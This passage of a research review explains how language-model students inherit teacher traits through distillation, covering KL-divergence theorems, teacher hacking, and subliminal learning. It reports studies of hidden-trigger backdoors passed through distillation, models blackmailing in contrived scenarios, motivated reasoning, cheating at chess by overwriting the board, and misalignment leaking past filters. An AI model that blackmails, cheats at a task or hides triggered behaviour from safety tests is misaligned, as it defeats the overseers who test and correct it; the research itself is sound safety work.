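Reverse KL can also make training sensitive to a few tokens. In Yu and colleagues' training, the 1% of tokens with the most negative scores supplied nearly half the total gradient. In September 2026, Piskorz and colleagues published a theorem showing how extreme this sensitivity can be.

Suppose two models write training text for the same student, and the total variation distance between their distributions over complete outputs is ε. With forward KL, the expected updates from the two sets of text differ by at most 2√2 · B · ε, where B limits how strongly the student's weights affect its logits. With reverse KL, no fixed multiple of ε bounds this difference, even if B is 1.

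The proof uses the student described earlier that matches its teacher except after one piece of text, where it chooses evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a tiny probability, δ. One writer never produces that piece of text, and the other produces it with probability ε. If outputs are two tokens long, the expected updates differ by

ε · (√2/8) · ln((1 − δ)/δ)

The difference grows slowly but without limit as δ shrinks, even though the writers stay equally close. If ε is 0.001, the difference is 0.0024 when δ is one in a million and 0.0049 when δ is one in a trillion. With forward KL, it would be about 0.00035 in both cases.

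The theorem concerns the expected size and direction of a single update. It does not imply that training with reverse KL must be unstable, or that the student's own text always works better than the teacher's. The forward-KL bound does not guarantee that two students will end up alike, and neither result limits how far a trained student can be from its teacher. Piskorz and colleagues also show that a bound does hold for reverse KL if the log-ratios between student and teacher stay within a fixed range R at every position. The updates then differ by at most 2 · B · R · ε.

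### When the teacher is only an approximation

A teacher usually approximates something else, such as the answers human experts would give. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a student copies the teacher too closely. They distilled a teacher from an oracle model, which represented the truth, and then distilled a student from the teacher. Because the oracle was a model, they could measure the student's distance from it directly.

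Teacher hacking occurs when a student keeps getting closer to its teacher while moving away from the oracle. In experiments, this happened when the student trained on a fixed set of the teacher's responses. The student's distance to the teacher at first shrank along a regular curve, and hacking appeared when the distance stopped following that curve. A developer without an oracle could watch for the same change.

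Teacher hacking did not occur when either the teacher or the student wrote fresh responses throughout training, so the student doesn't have to write the text itself to avoid the problem. Tiapkin and colleagues attribute the absence of hacking to more diverse data, and found that more varied prompts or a larger fixed dataset also helped.

Fresh responses can't help if the student starts out closer to the truth than its teacher, because successful imitation then makes it worse. Li and colleagues showed this by using on-policy training to make a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which had improved through reinforcement learning, imitate the version of itself from before that training. The student lost all its gains. It also fell to about its level before reinforcement learning when it imitated a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, even though that teacher had scored slightly higher than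 the student.

### Which deviations on-policy training can limit

On-policy training is good at finding things that a student does often and its teacher almost never does. Thinking Machines Lab's run had about 300,000 rollouts, so a student that did something harmful 1% of the time would have done it about 3,000 times in training. If the teacher did it once in a million outputs, the tokens of each harmful output would have had a total score of about −9. But a fault that the student showed only once in a million outputs would have had about a one-in-four chance of appearing during the run.

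A developer can also use the scores to estimate a limit on how far the student departs from its teacher. Adding up the scores for each output, then averaging these totals over many outputs, gives an estimate of the reverse KL on the training prompts. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, R1-Distill-1.5B reached a loss of 0.017 per token with its best teacher. If that loss held over 1,000 tokens, the total would be 17 nats. A limit of 13.8 nats is already loose enough to let the student always produce an output that its teacher would produce one time in a million.

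The student's starting behaviour may restrict what it learns. In Cui and colleagues' successful runs, the student became much more accurate, but they found no AIME problem that it could solve only after distillation, because the original student could solve them all when given up to 1,024 attempts per problem. This is reassuring if the worry is that distillation will give the student new abilities. It is less reassuring if the worry is that distillation will worsen the student's existing bad habits, since the student in the collapsed run wrote some repetitive answers from the start.

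These limits do not apply to prompts missing from training, and staying close to the teacher does not protect the student if the teacher is unsafe. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* describes an attack in which the teacher had a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour and the training prompts contained that trigger. A previously clean student learned to behave harmfully when the trigger appeared. It also became better at refusing harmful requests without the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have rated it safer than before.

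## Which teacher behaviours are inherited, lost or amplified

A student can be close to its teacher in some behaviours and far from it in others. A single KL figure doesn't show which, so researchers also measure individual traits. A trait is a behavioural tendency with a measurable rate, such as refusing harmful requests.

Three rates show what distillation did to a trait: the teacher's (t), the student's before training (b) and the student's after training (a). The share of the gap that the student closed is

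share transferred = (a − b) / (t − b)

If the teacher shows a trait 90% of the time and the student goes from 10% to 50%, the student has closed half the gap between them. Its share is 0.5, and it has inherited part of the trait. A share above 1 means the student has overshot its teacher, so distillation has amplified the trait. If the student's rate doesn't change, the trait did not transfer. A student can also lose a good trait of its own during training.

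Training on any teacher's responses changes a student somewhat, so a good experiment also needs a control, such as the same student trained on a different teacher's responses. The control matters most for a base model, which has only learned to continue text and hardly behaves like an assistant before fine-tuning.

### Habits that the training data does not show

*What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (Ojha, Li et al., 2023) tested whether image classifiers inherit properties from a teacher that their own training never directly demonstrates. The teacher learned to ignore colour changes by training on photos with altered colours, and it gave a photo and its recoloured version the same label 92.5% of the time. A model trained without a teacher did this 71.3% of the time and a distilled student 82.1%, although neither had trained on recoloured photos. Distillation therefore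 closed about half the gap to the teacher. Students of a teacher without the colour training scored considerably lower, so the effect came from this particular teacher.

Students inherited weaknesses in the same way. The researchers altered images to fool a ResNet-50 teacher, then tested those images on smaller networks. The images fooled a network trained without the teacher 44.2% of the time, and networks distilled from the teacher 48–52% of the time. With another pair of networks, images designed to fool an unrelated model fooled distilled and independently trained students about equally often. Distillation had passed on some of the teacher's weaknesses without making the students easier to fool in general.

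Ojha and colleagues also report that an otherwise fair student can inherit bias from an unfair teacher. This is evidence that students inherit social bias, but not that distillation amplifies it. Amplification would mean that the student is more biased than its teacher, not just more biased than a student trained alone.

### Copying the teacher's mistakes

Mason-Williams and colleagues found that students took little from teachers that fitted their labels almost perfectly. They also examined what students copy when they do copy. They split the test inputs into those the teacher got right and those it got wrong, then compared the distilled student's agreement with the teacher to the best control network's in each group.

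Students' agreement with their teachers rose much more on the teachers' wrong answers than on their right ones. With the TinyImageNet teacher trained on distorted images, agreement rose by about 12 percentage points on wrong answers and far less on right ones. For a small language model trained to predict Shakespeare one character at a time, it rose by up to 10 points on the teacher's wrong predictions and just over 2 on the right ones. Both gains were larger in wider students. Going from a tenth of the teacher's width to the full width multiplied the gain on right answers by about 2.4 and the gain on wrong answers by more than 5.

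The researchers conclude that distillation favours a teacher's errors over its knowledge. This may be too strong, because some of the asymmetry could arise from there being more disagreement to remove on the teacher's errors. Suppose a network trained alone already agrees with the teacher on 95% of the inputs the teacher gets right and 50% of those the teacher gets wrong. If distillation removes a fifth of the disagreement in each group, agreement rises by 1 percentage point on the right answers and by 10 on the wrong ones, even though the student copies both equally readily.

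The result still matters for safety because a distilled student repeats more of its teacher's errors than an independently trained model would. Better accuracy can hide this. For example, the Shakespeare student was more accurate than a network trained without a teacher (58.1% against 57.4%) in the same setting where it copied the most errors.

### A student that blackmailed more than its teacher

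In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team published informal experiments on three unwanted traits of its Gemini 3 Flash model:

- Date confusion is how often the model doubts that the year is 2026. The test has 800 prompts that ask for summaries of documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail is how often the model resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.
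- Negative emotion is how strongly the model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong, on a scale from 0 to 10.

The team wanted to know where in supervised fine-tuning these traits came from. They took 10,000 random prompts from the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3, an open model without the traits, and kept the prompts fixed while varying which model answered them. One set of answers was Olmo's original training data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The team then trained the Gemini 3 Flash base model on each set separately.

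The student's rates of date confusion and blackmail depended largely on the teacher. Both behaviours persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the training answers, but not when the student trained on the Olmo data. With all three named teachers, the student's rates broadly followed the teacher's, though the students showed less date confusion and more blackmail than their teachers.

The amplified blackmail is direct evidence that a student can behave worse than the model it imitates. This is consistent with the mathematics of divergence, which limits the student only on prompts where it is close to the teacher. Training brings the student closer to the teacher on the 10,000 training prompts, but the two can still differ widely in a scenario unlike most of them.

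Negative emotion, by contrast, depended little on the choice of teacher, but it fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual prompts to Olmo's. The team did not establish whether Gemini's usual prompts leave the right behaviour unclear or draw out frustrated responses that the student then copies.

### Replacing responses works better than deleting them

Google DeepMind found that deleting training examples of an unwanted trait, the natural fix for a developer to try, works surprisingly poorly. The team selected small groups of prompts that seemed related to a trait, then either deleted them or replaced one model's responses with another's.

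For date confusion, the group was the 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date. For blackmail, it was the 540 prompts where a response involved role-play. The results had the same pattern for both traits:

| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait in the student |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's responses | Olmo data | Present |
| Olmo data | Gemini's responses | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's responses | Present |
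| Deleted | Olmo data | Absent |

Deleting the role-play prompts leaves the student with no examples of role-play, so it has to generalise from Gemini's other 9,460 responses, which apparently lead to the same behaviour. Replacing the responses to those prompts gives it 540 examples of different behaviour. Replacement is also a bigger intervention, which may account for part of the difference.

The team thinks that Gemini tends to play along with fictional scenarios, and that a student which learns this tendency also plays along with the blackmail scenario. Because the connection between role-play and blackmail is not obvious in advance, someone searching the data for threats or coercion could easily miss the responses that mattered.

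Blackmail was also easier to pass on than date confusion. When the team mixed Gemini's responses into the Olmo data at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the proportion from Gemini, while a smaller proportion was enough to pass on blackmail. Nearly every group of Gemini responses they tried affected the blackmail rate. Even using Gemini's responses to just 89 safety prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail. At least one of the models had refused to answer each of these prompts.

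### Why a trait survives filtering

Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for why filtering fails. The evidence in the table concerns date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | How the trait would survive | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mild examples | Weak forms of the trait escape the filter, and the student generalises to stronger forms | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Apparently unrelated responses transmit the trait between models with the same starting weights | Unlikely, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash have different starting weights |
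| Persona from pretraining | The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts behaviour it associates with Gemini | A simple version is unlikely, because the three traits behaved differently |
| Persona from fine-tuning | The student infers what kind of assistant would write such responses, and that assistant has the trait | Still possible |
| Missing guidance | The prompts don't cover the test situation, so the student falls back on pretraining | Not the main cause, because new responses to the same prompts removed the trait |
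| Misleading prompts | The selection of prompts produces the trait, whoever answers them | Not the main cause, for the same reason |
| Fixed in pretraining | Any fine-tuning data would produce the trait | Ruled out by the same result |

The two remaining explanations have different implications for a developer filtering the training data. If mild examples are the cause, a more sensitive filter might eventually catch them, but if the student infers a whole character from thousands of ordinary responses, there may be no particular examples to remove.

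A later replication with openly available models tested a more sensitive filter. Gemma 3 27B, which expresses a lot of negative emotion, answered 20,000 general prompts, and a Qwen3.5 base model with 9 billion parameters was then trained on the answers. Before training, a grading model was used to remove every response that scored even 1 out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the test, more than a student of a Llama model, though its outbursts were much milder than Gemma's. Combining several passes of the filter removed about twice as many responses but lowered the average only to 0.63.

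The replication also removed every response that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying itself as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion, so what it learned about Gemma in pretraining does not explain the emotion by itself.

The blackmail replication trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super on answers from Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run of the test. The student's blackmail rate rose from about 5% to 26%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate at 26%, while replacing their answers with those of a model that rarely blackmails reduced it to 8.7%. This closely matches the result from Gemini. The student still blackmailed far less often than its teacher, so the replication supports inheritance of blackmail but not amplification.

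### Motivated reasoning

A student can also inherit motivated reasoning, which means starting from a preferred conclusion and finding arguments for it. In *Motivated reasoning can transfer through supervised distillation*, Koghuashvili (2026) used a version of Qwen3.5-9B that an earlier project had trained to favour gambles and that sometimes rationalised its choices.

The motivated teacher and the original Qwen3.5-9B each wrote reasoning and answers for three datasets. The first contained dilemmas in which either option was allowed, the second contained dilemmas with a rule requiring the guaranteed option over the gamble, and the third was 10% rule-bound dilemmas and 90% everyday tasks. Koghuashvili trained a separate Qwen student on each of the six sets of responses. Students of the motivated teacher could learn to rationalise breaking the rule, even when trained only on dilemmas where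 either option was allowed. A filter for violations would have found nothing in that data, because none of the responses broke a rule.

The trait also transferred to Gemma 4 12B and to a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. These students acquired a bad habit that reinforcement learning can produce, though they had no reinforcement learning of their own. Fine-tuning on text from a model already trained with reinforcement learning may therefore not avoid such habits.

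### A censoring teacher and a student that answered freely

Some traits don't transfer. *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026) tested whether GPT-OSS-120B, an open American model, would learn the political censorship of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, when trained on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek. The researchers work for CTGT, which promotes its own finance models in the same report and so has a commercial interest in showing that this kind of distillation is safe. CTGT has released the models, test prompts and evaluation code, so others can check the result.

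The test pairs a question about a topic that is sensitive in China, such as the famine during the Great Leap Forward, with one about a comparable event elsewhere, such as the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies score each answer for censorship from 0 to 100. The difference between the scores in a pair separates censorship about China from a general reluctance to discuss grim subjects.

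| Model | China-sensitive questions | Matched questions | Average gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (teacher) | 71.21 | 25.76 | +45.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B before training | 15.75 | 15.32 | +0.43 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained by DeepSeek | 14.08 | 15.49 | −1.39 |
| GPT-OSS-120B trained on its own corrected answers | 15.45 | 15.24 | +0.26 |

These figures cover the 76 pairs on core political topics. Another 76 pairs concerned politically significant economic events, such as a bank freeze in Henan. Across all 152 pairs, the teacher's gap was 32 points and the three versions of GPT-OSS-120B had gaps of about 3 or 4. The student improved at financial reasoning and showed no measurable increase in censorship.

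The result is convincing for this student and these training data, but it does not show that censorship can never transfer. In the open-model replication, the student was a Llama 3.2 base model with 3 billion parameters, trained on Qwen3.5-9B's answers to general prompts. After training, it denied about 35% of documented facts that are sensitive in China, compared with about 1% before training and 44% for its teacher. A filter had found only 4 responses about sensitive Chinese topics among 20,000 and removed them, so the student must have learned this behaviour from Qwen's other answers.

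Supplying the missing guidance helped here too. Adding 660 questions about China, answered by a more honest model, to the training data reduced the student's denial rate to about 5%. When Qwen supplied the answers to the same questions instead, the student's rate rose to 48%.

### Refusals and other safeguards

Distillation could fail to transfer desirable behaviours for the same reason it failed to transfer DeepSeek's censorship. Examples of a teacher's financial reasoning contain very few refusals, whether to discuss Tiananmen or to help build a weapon, so training only on them is unlikely to teach a student to refuse dangerous requests if it doesn't already.

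Distillation can also weaken refusals the student already has. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, weakened two teachers' tendency to refuse harmful requests, then trained students on the teachers' answers to harmless prompts. The students became more willing to comply with harmful requests, although their training data contained none. In one model family, this happened only after the teacher's refusals had largely broken down, while in the other, the student's compliance rose steadily as the teacher's refusals weakened. Both sets of students remained safer than their most weakened teachers. Each student started from the same model as its teacher, which makes it easier for traits to pass through apparently unrelated data.

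Students can lose useful abilities too. *Why does off model sft degrade capabilities* describes Qwen models that got worse after training on the outputs of Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, although both teachers were stronger than the students. A line fitted to the results predicts substantial losses even when the teacher and student perform equally well, so imitation of a weaker teacher can't fully explain the losses. They also depended little on how unlikely the teacher's text was under the student model.

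Developers would welcome some losses. Suppose a developer has trained a teacher to suppress a dangerous ability, and the ability never appears in its responses. A student trained on those responses from random weights has little to learn the ability from, though a pretrained student may already have it from its own pretraining. Training on text is probably safer here than training on soft targets, because the teacher's small probabilities could reveal the suppressed ability, much as they taught Hinton and colleagues' student to recognise 3s when it had never seen one.

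### Copying a model without permission

The loss of safeguards is a particular concern when a developer distils another company's model without permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines this "adversarial distillation" as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. OpenAI had found operators manipulating its models into revealing their hidden reasoning.

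The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warned in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that malicious actors could copy a model's core capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) argues that illicit distillation lets developers copy capabilities without building matching safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) also presents distillation as a safety issue.

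*OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI is mainly concerned about the transfer of abilities with both helpful and harmful uses, such as finding ways to break into computer systems. The company trained students on coding and defensive security tasks, followed by a little reinforcement learning. Students that saw the teacher's exact reasoning outperformed those that saw only summaries. OpenAI has therefore made its models' reasoning harder to extract. On an internal test, extraction attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that users also need this reasoning, because it often gives the first sign that an automated process is going wrong.

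There are good reasons to expect a student to lose some of its teacher's safeguards. A company's protections include software that runs outside the model, such as classifiers that scan its output, and a student can't acquire that software by imitating text. The copier also chooses the prompts, so someone who wants coding ability will collect successful solutions, and can delete any refusals before training. OpenAI and Anthropic have a commercial reason to discourage copying as well as a safety reason, because they sell access to their models.

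A copied model can still be safe. Its developer can add new safeguards, and some of the teacher's caution may transfer through ordinary responses, as other traits have. But the teacher's developer has no control over either.

### What decides whether a trait transfers

The results differ most clearly on censorship, which transferred to the Llama student but not to GPT-OSS. The table compares these two cases with the Nemotron student that learned to blackmail.

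| Trait | Starting model | Training prompts | Before | Teacher | After | Share transferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of facts sensitive in China | Llama 3.2 3B, base model | General | 1% | 44% | 35% | 79% |
| Blackmail | Nemotron 3 Super, already an assistant | General | 5% | about 100% | 26% | 22% |
| Censorship gap | GPT-OSS-120B, already an assistant | Finance | 0.4 points | 45.5 points | −1.4 points | about 0% |

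The training prompts may explain the difference. A teacher's answers to finance problems reveal little about how it handles disputed facts, while its answers to general prompts show how it responds on thousands of subjects. The starting model may also matter. GPT-OSS already had settled ways of answering political questions, but the Llama base model had to learn how to answer questions at all, and Qwen was its only example. Still, Nemotron's increase in blackmail shows that an established assistant can also inherit a trait. Training both students on both kinds of prompt, with the same censoring teacher, would help separate the two explanations.

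The amount of data seems to matter less than which prompts it covers. Replacing about 5% of the responses in Google DeepMind's data was enough to remove blackmail, and 660 honest answers largely overcame the influence of 20,000 answers from Qwen. The amount still matters, since date confusion rose steadily as the team added more of Gemini's responses.

Similar architectures can make inheritance easier. Ojha and colleagues found that images designed to fool a teacher were more likely to fool its distilled student when both were convolutional networks, a common design for image classifiers. When the teacher was a transformer and the student a convolutional network, distillation made almost no difference. Nearly all language models use similar designs, so differences in architecture may rarely prevent inheritance between them, and motivated reasoning did transfer between model families.

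A student also needs enough ability to show the trait. In the open-model replication, a Llama student with 3 billion parameters almost never blackmailed anyone, but it was too weak to take part in the scenario coherently. Google DeepMind suspects that Olmo 3 avoided blackmail for a similar reason. A low rate in a small student may mean that it can't yet carry out the behaviour, and a more capable student trained on the same responses could behave differently.

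## Traits passed on through apparently unrelated data

A developer who knows that a teacher has a bad habit can delete every visible example of it from the training data. The student may still pick up the habit, even if the deletion is perfect and only lists of numbers remain. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection with it.

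### Owls in number sequences

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Give a model a trait by fine-tuning it or by adding a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), such as one telling it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short sequences of numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
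4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers, without the system prompt, and ask this student about its favourite animal.

The control is a student trained on numbers from the original model with no system prompt, to check whether training on numbers alone changes a model's favourite animal. *Nature* published the work in April 2026. Nature Asia's press release *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite.

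Misalignment also transferred. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number sequences, then removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers still produced harmful answers. In a more realistic version, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and looked harmless. The student trained on this reasoning became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. Teachers also passed on preferences through computer code they wrote.

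To check whether the filter had missed signs of the trait, Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, showed models the data as examples in a prompt, and read many of the examples themselves. None of these methods reliably detected the trait. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the general result for Qwen2.5-7B, with slightly larger effects for eagles, pandas and phoenixes than in the original study.

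### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a teacher and student that start from the same weights. Suppose the teacher has moved a short way from those weights, and the student then takes one small enough gradient step towards the teacher's outputs. Whatever the inputs were, the step either moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or has no effect in that direction, but it cannot move them away.

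The result follows from a first-order calculation, which treats small changes as linear. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and L the loss that gives the teacher its trait, such as a loss that falls as the model expresses a stronger preference for owls. The teacher takes a small step u = −ε∇L(θ₀). For any input, let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights.

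1. The teacher's output differs from the student's by about Ju.
2. The student's squared error is ½‖Ju‖², and a gradient step of size η to reduce it changes the student's weights by v = ηJᵀJu.
3. The overlap between the two changes is u · v = η‖Ju‖², which is never negative.
4. The student's loss on the teacher's original task changes by about ∇L · v = −(η/ε)‖Ju‖², which is never positive.

The last line implies that training on numbers either strengthens the student's preference for owls or leaves it unchanged. The input affects only J, and a square can't be negative, so the sign of the change is the same for numbers, code or random noise. The sign is also the same with a cross-entropy loss.

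A model with two weights, both starting at zero, shows how a trait can pass through apparently unrelated data. Suppose its preference for owls is w₁ + w₂ and its output on a number prompt is w₁ − 0.5w₂. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weights to (0.1, 0.1), which also changes its number output from 0 to 0.05. A student trained to move its number output halfway to the teacher's, to 0.025, ends up with weights of (0.02, −0.01). Its preference for owls rises from 0 to 0.01, although it was not trained on owls.

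In a real network, the starting weights determine how each output responds to a change in the weights. A student with different starting weights might have a number output of −w₁ + 0.5w₂. Learning the same numbers would then move its weights to (−0.02, 0.01) and slightly reduce its preference for owls.

The theorem has demanding conditions:

- The teacher and student have the same architecture and the same starting weights. For a fine-tuned language model, these are the weights of the base model, after pretraining.
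- The teacher's weights are still close to the starting point.
- The student takes a single, sufficiently small step of ordinary gradient descent.
- The student's loss rewards matching the teacher's outputs. If the student sees only sampled answers, the result holds on average over the samples.

The theorem also leaves the size of the effect undetermined. It doesn't directly cover the owl teacher, which got its preference from a system prompt rather than a change in its weights. To apply the theorem there, we have to assume that the prompt acts much like a small change in weights.

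Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect on MNIST's handwritten digits. As Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, the network has ten outputs for the digit classes and some extra outputs with no meaning, and both sets depend on the same internal layers. Training the teacher to classify digits changes the shared layers and therefore the extra outputs too. The student then learns to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. It still classifies digits far better than chance, because its shared layers have moved towards the teacher's. Hinton and colleagues' student had learned to recognise 3s without seeing any, but it had seen other digits and the teacher's probabilities for "3".

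In Li and colleagues' experiments, traits passed through apparently unrelated data only when the student shared the teacher's starting weights. Transfer also depended on the number of extra outputs, which limits how much information about the shared layers can reach the student. Noise transferred traits better than real images did, probably because it activates more of the network.

### Why shared weights did not help in 2021

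In Stanton and colleagues' test on image classifiers, starting the student from the teacher's initial weights did not measurably change how well the two agreed. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies to one small step near the start. Their teacher had moved a long way from its random initial weights by the end of training, and the student then took many steps of its own.

The MNIST teacher and student also trained for many steps, so the distance can't be the whole explanation. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) found that the direction that matched the teacher's extra outputs stayed weakly but consistently aligned with the direction that improved digit classification throughout that training, and that this alignment contributed to what the student learned.

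The two experiments also measure different things. The MNIST student gets no direct information about digits, so even a small shift towards the teacher shows up as better-than-chance accuracy. The 2021 students all learned from the teacher's class probabilities on real photos, a much stronger signal that a student can learn from whatever its starting weights. A small extra effect from sharing the teacher's starting weights could easily go unnoticed in the overall agreement rate. Shared starting weights can therefore pass on a trait without making the student a close copy of the teacher.

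### How numbers could transmit a preference

The theorem explains why a student moves towards its teacher, but not which numbers matter or what the student learns from them. Researchers have proposed three main answers.

In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues suggest that some tokens are entangled, so that making one more likely also makes another more likely. A language model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents them with only a few thousand internal dimensions, so some unrelated tokens have to share directions. In their account, a teacher that has a preference for owls writes "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" more often also becomes more likely to write "owl".

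Without any training, telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 raised the probability that it preferred cats from 1% to 90%. For most animals, the numbers entangled with the animal in this way were also more common in data written by the teacher that loved it. With GPT-4.1 nano, restricting the teacher to tokens with a probability above 5% cut the success rate for passing on a preference for owls from 60% to about 28%, so unlikely tokens contribute to the transfer but do not explain all of it.

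Schrodi and colleagues found that the preference still transfers when the training data exclude entangled tokens. They point to divergence tokens, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. For example, an owl-loving teacher might continue a sequence with 412 where a cat-loving one would write 587. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that leaving these positions out of the student's training eliminated the effect.

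The third proposal concerns what the student learns. Each layer of a language model turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the prompt "You love cats" acts roughly like a steering vector, and that a student trained on the numbers the teacher generates under that prompt learns a similar vector.

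The teacher's vector was the average difference between its activations with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. Removing this vector while the teacher wrote its numbers almost eliminated the student's preference. Adding it to a model with no cat prompt made that model's numbers pass on the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned vector removed more than half of the trait.

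This would explain why some animals transfer and others do not. Across 16 animals, those whose vectors changed the original model's preference most also tended to transfer best. The vector had no effect for four animals, and none of them transferred. It would also explain why transfer usually needs a shared base model. Adding a vector has some effects that any reader would recognise, such as talk of cats, and others that are quirks of the particular model. Filtering removes the recognisable effects and leaves quirks that another model can't interpret. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) provides some support. Adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student share made transfer considerably stronger, as we would expect if the signal depends on quirks in those weights.

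These accounts are partly compatible, since tokens can provide the evidence a student learns a vector from. But where the signal is in the data seems to vary between models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the teacher's sequences with random numbers, drawn to match only how often each number came first in the teacher's answers. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in small Pythia models, so most of the signal was often in the frequencies, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. In earlier experiments, shuffling the numbers in GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma data had removed most of the effect.

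### Skills, triggers and cheating

In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. In each experiment in the table, the teacher and student came from the same base model.

| Trait | Training data | Student before | Student after | Teacher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counting letters correctly | Answers to everyday instructions | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
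| Answering in French after a female name | Number sequences | not reported | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Trying to cheat at computer chess | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The French-speaking student never answered in French after a male name or no name, so it had learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. A safety test without the trigger would have missed the behaviour. In the chess task, the model can beat its opponent only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the board. Students of an ordinary teacher, or of teachers steered with random vectors, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers alone did not cause the cheating.

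Dubiński and colleagues also taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network, a skill the student can't have had before. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, against 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The skill transferred only when the student matched the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. When trained only on sampled text, the student learned to format its answers correctly but not to predict the outputs.

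A steering vector does not fully explain these skills. The best vector the researchers found for letter counting scored 48.8%, below the student's 59.8%. When the correct count was higher than any in the teacher's training, the vector produced no right answers, while the student got 11.1% right.

A student may also acquire a related trait more strongly than the one its teacher has. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), a teacher that preferred emerald could raise a student's probability of naming green by a larger factor than its probability of naming emerald. Some other trait gained more than the teacher's own in 75.3% of 900 comparisons. A developer who tests only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss much of what the student learned.

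### The dispute over low-rank adaptation

In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is a side effect of one popular training method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap alternative to full fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds a small trainable correction:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide matrix with r rows. The rank r limits how many independent directions the correction can have, and α sets its scale. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter trains 65,536 and a rank-1 adapter trains 8,192.

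Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at middling adapter ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent under full fine-tuning. Transfer also depended on context. They trained one student with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers generated by a teacher that favoured wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers, compared with 12.9% with an empty prompt and a baseline of 8.9%. Switching off the adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect for the animals they tested. They concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile way to pass on behaviour.

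In November, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) corrected the result on rank from Nief and colleagues, who had used one learning rate for every rank even though low ranks need much larger ones. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter did so 87% of the time.

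They suspected that regularisation in general was the cause, low rank being one form of it. They added penalties on large weights to a rank-256 adapter that had barely picked up the preference from 10,000 examples. With the penalties, the preference became about as strong as in a rank-8 student without them, or stronger.

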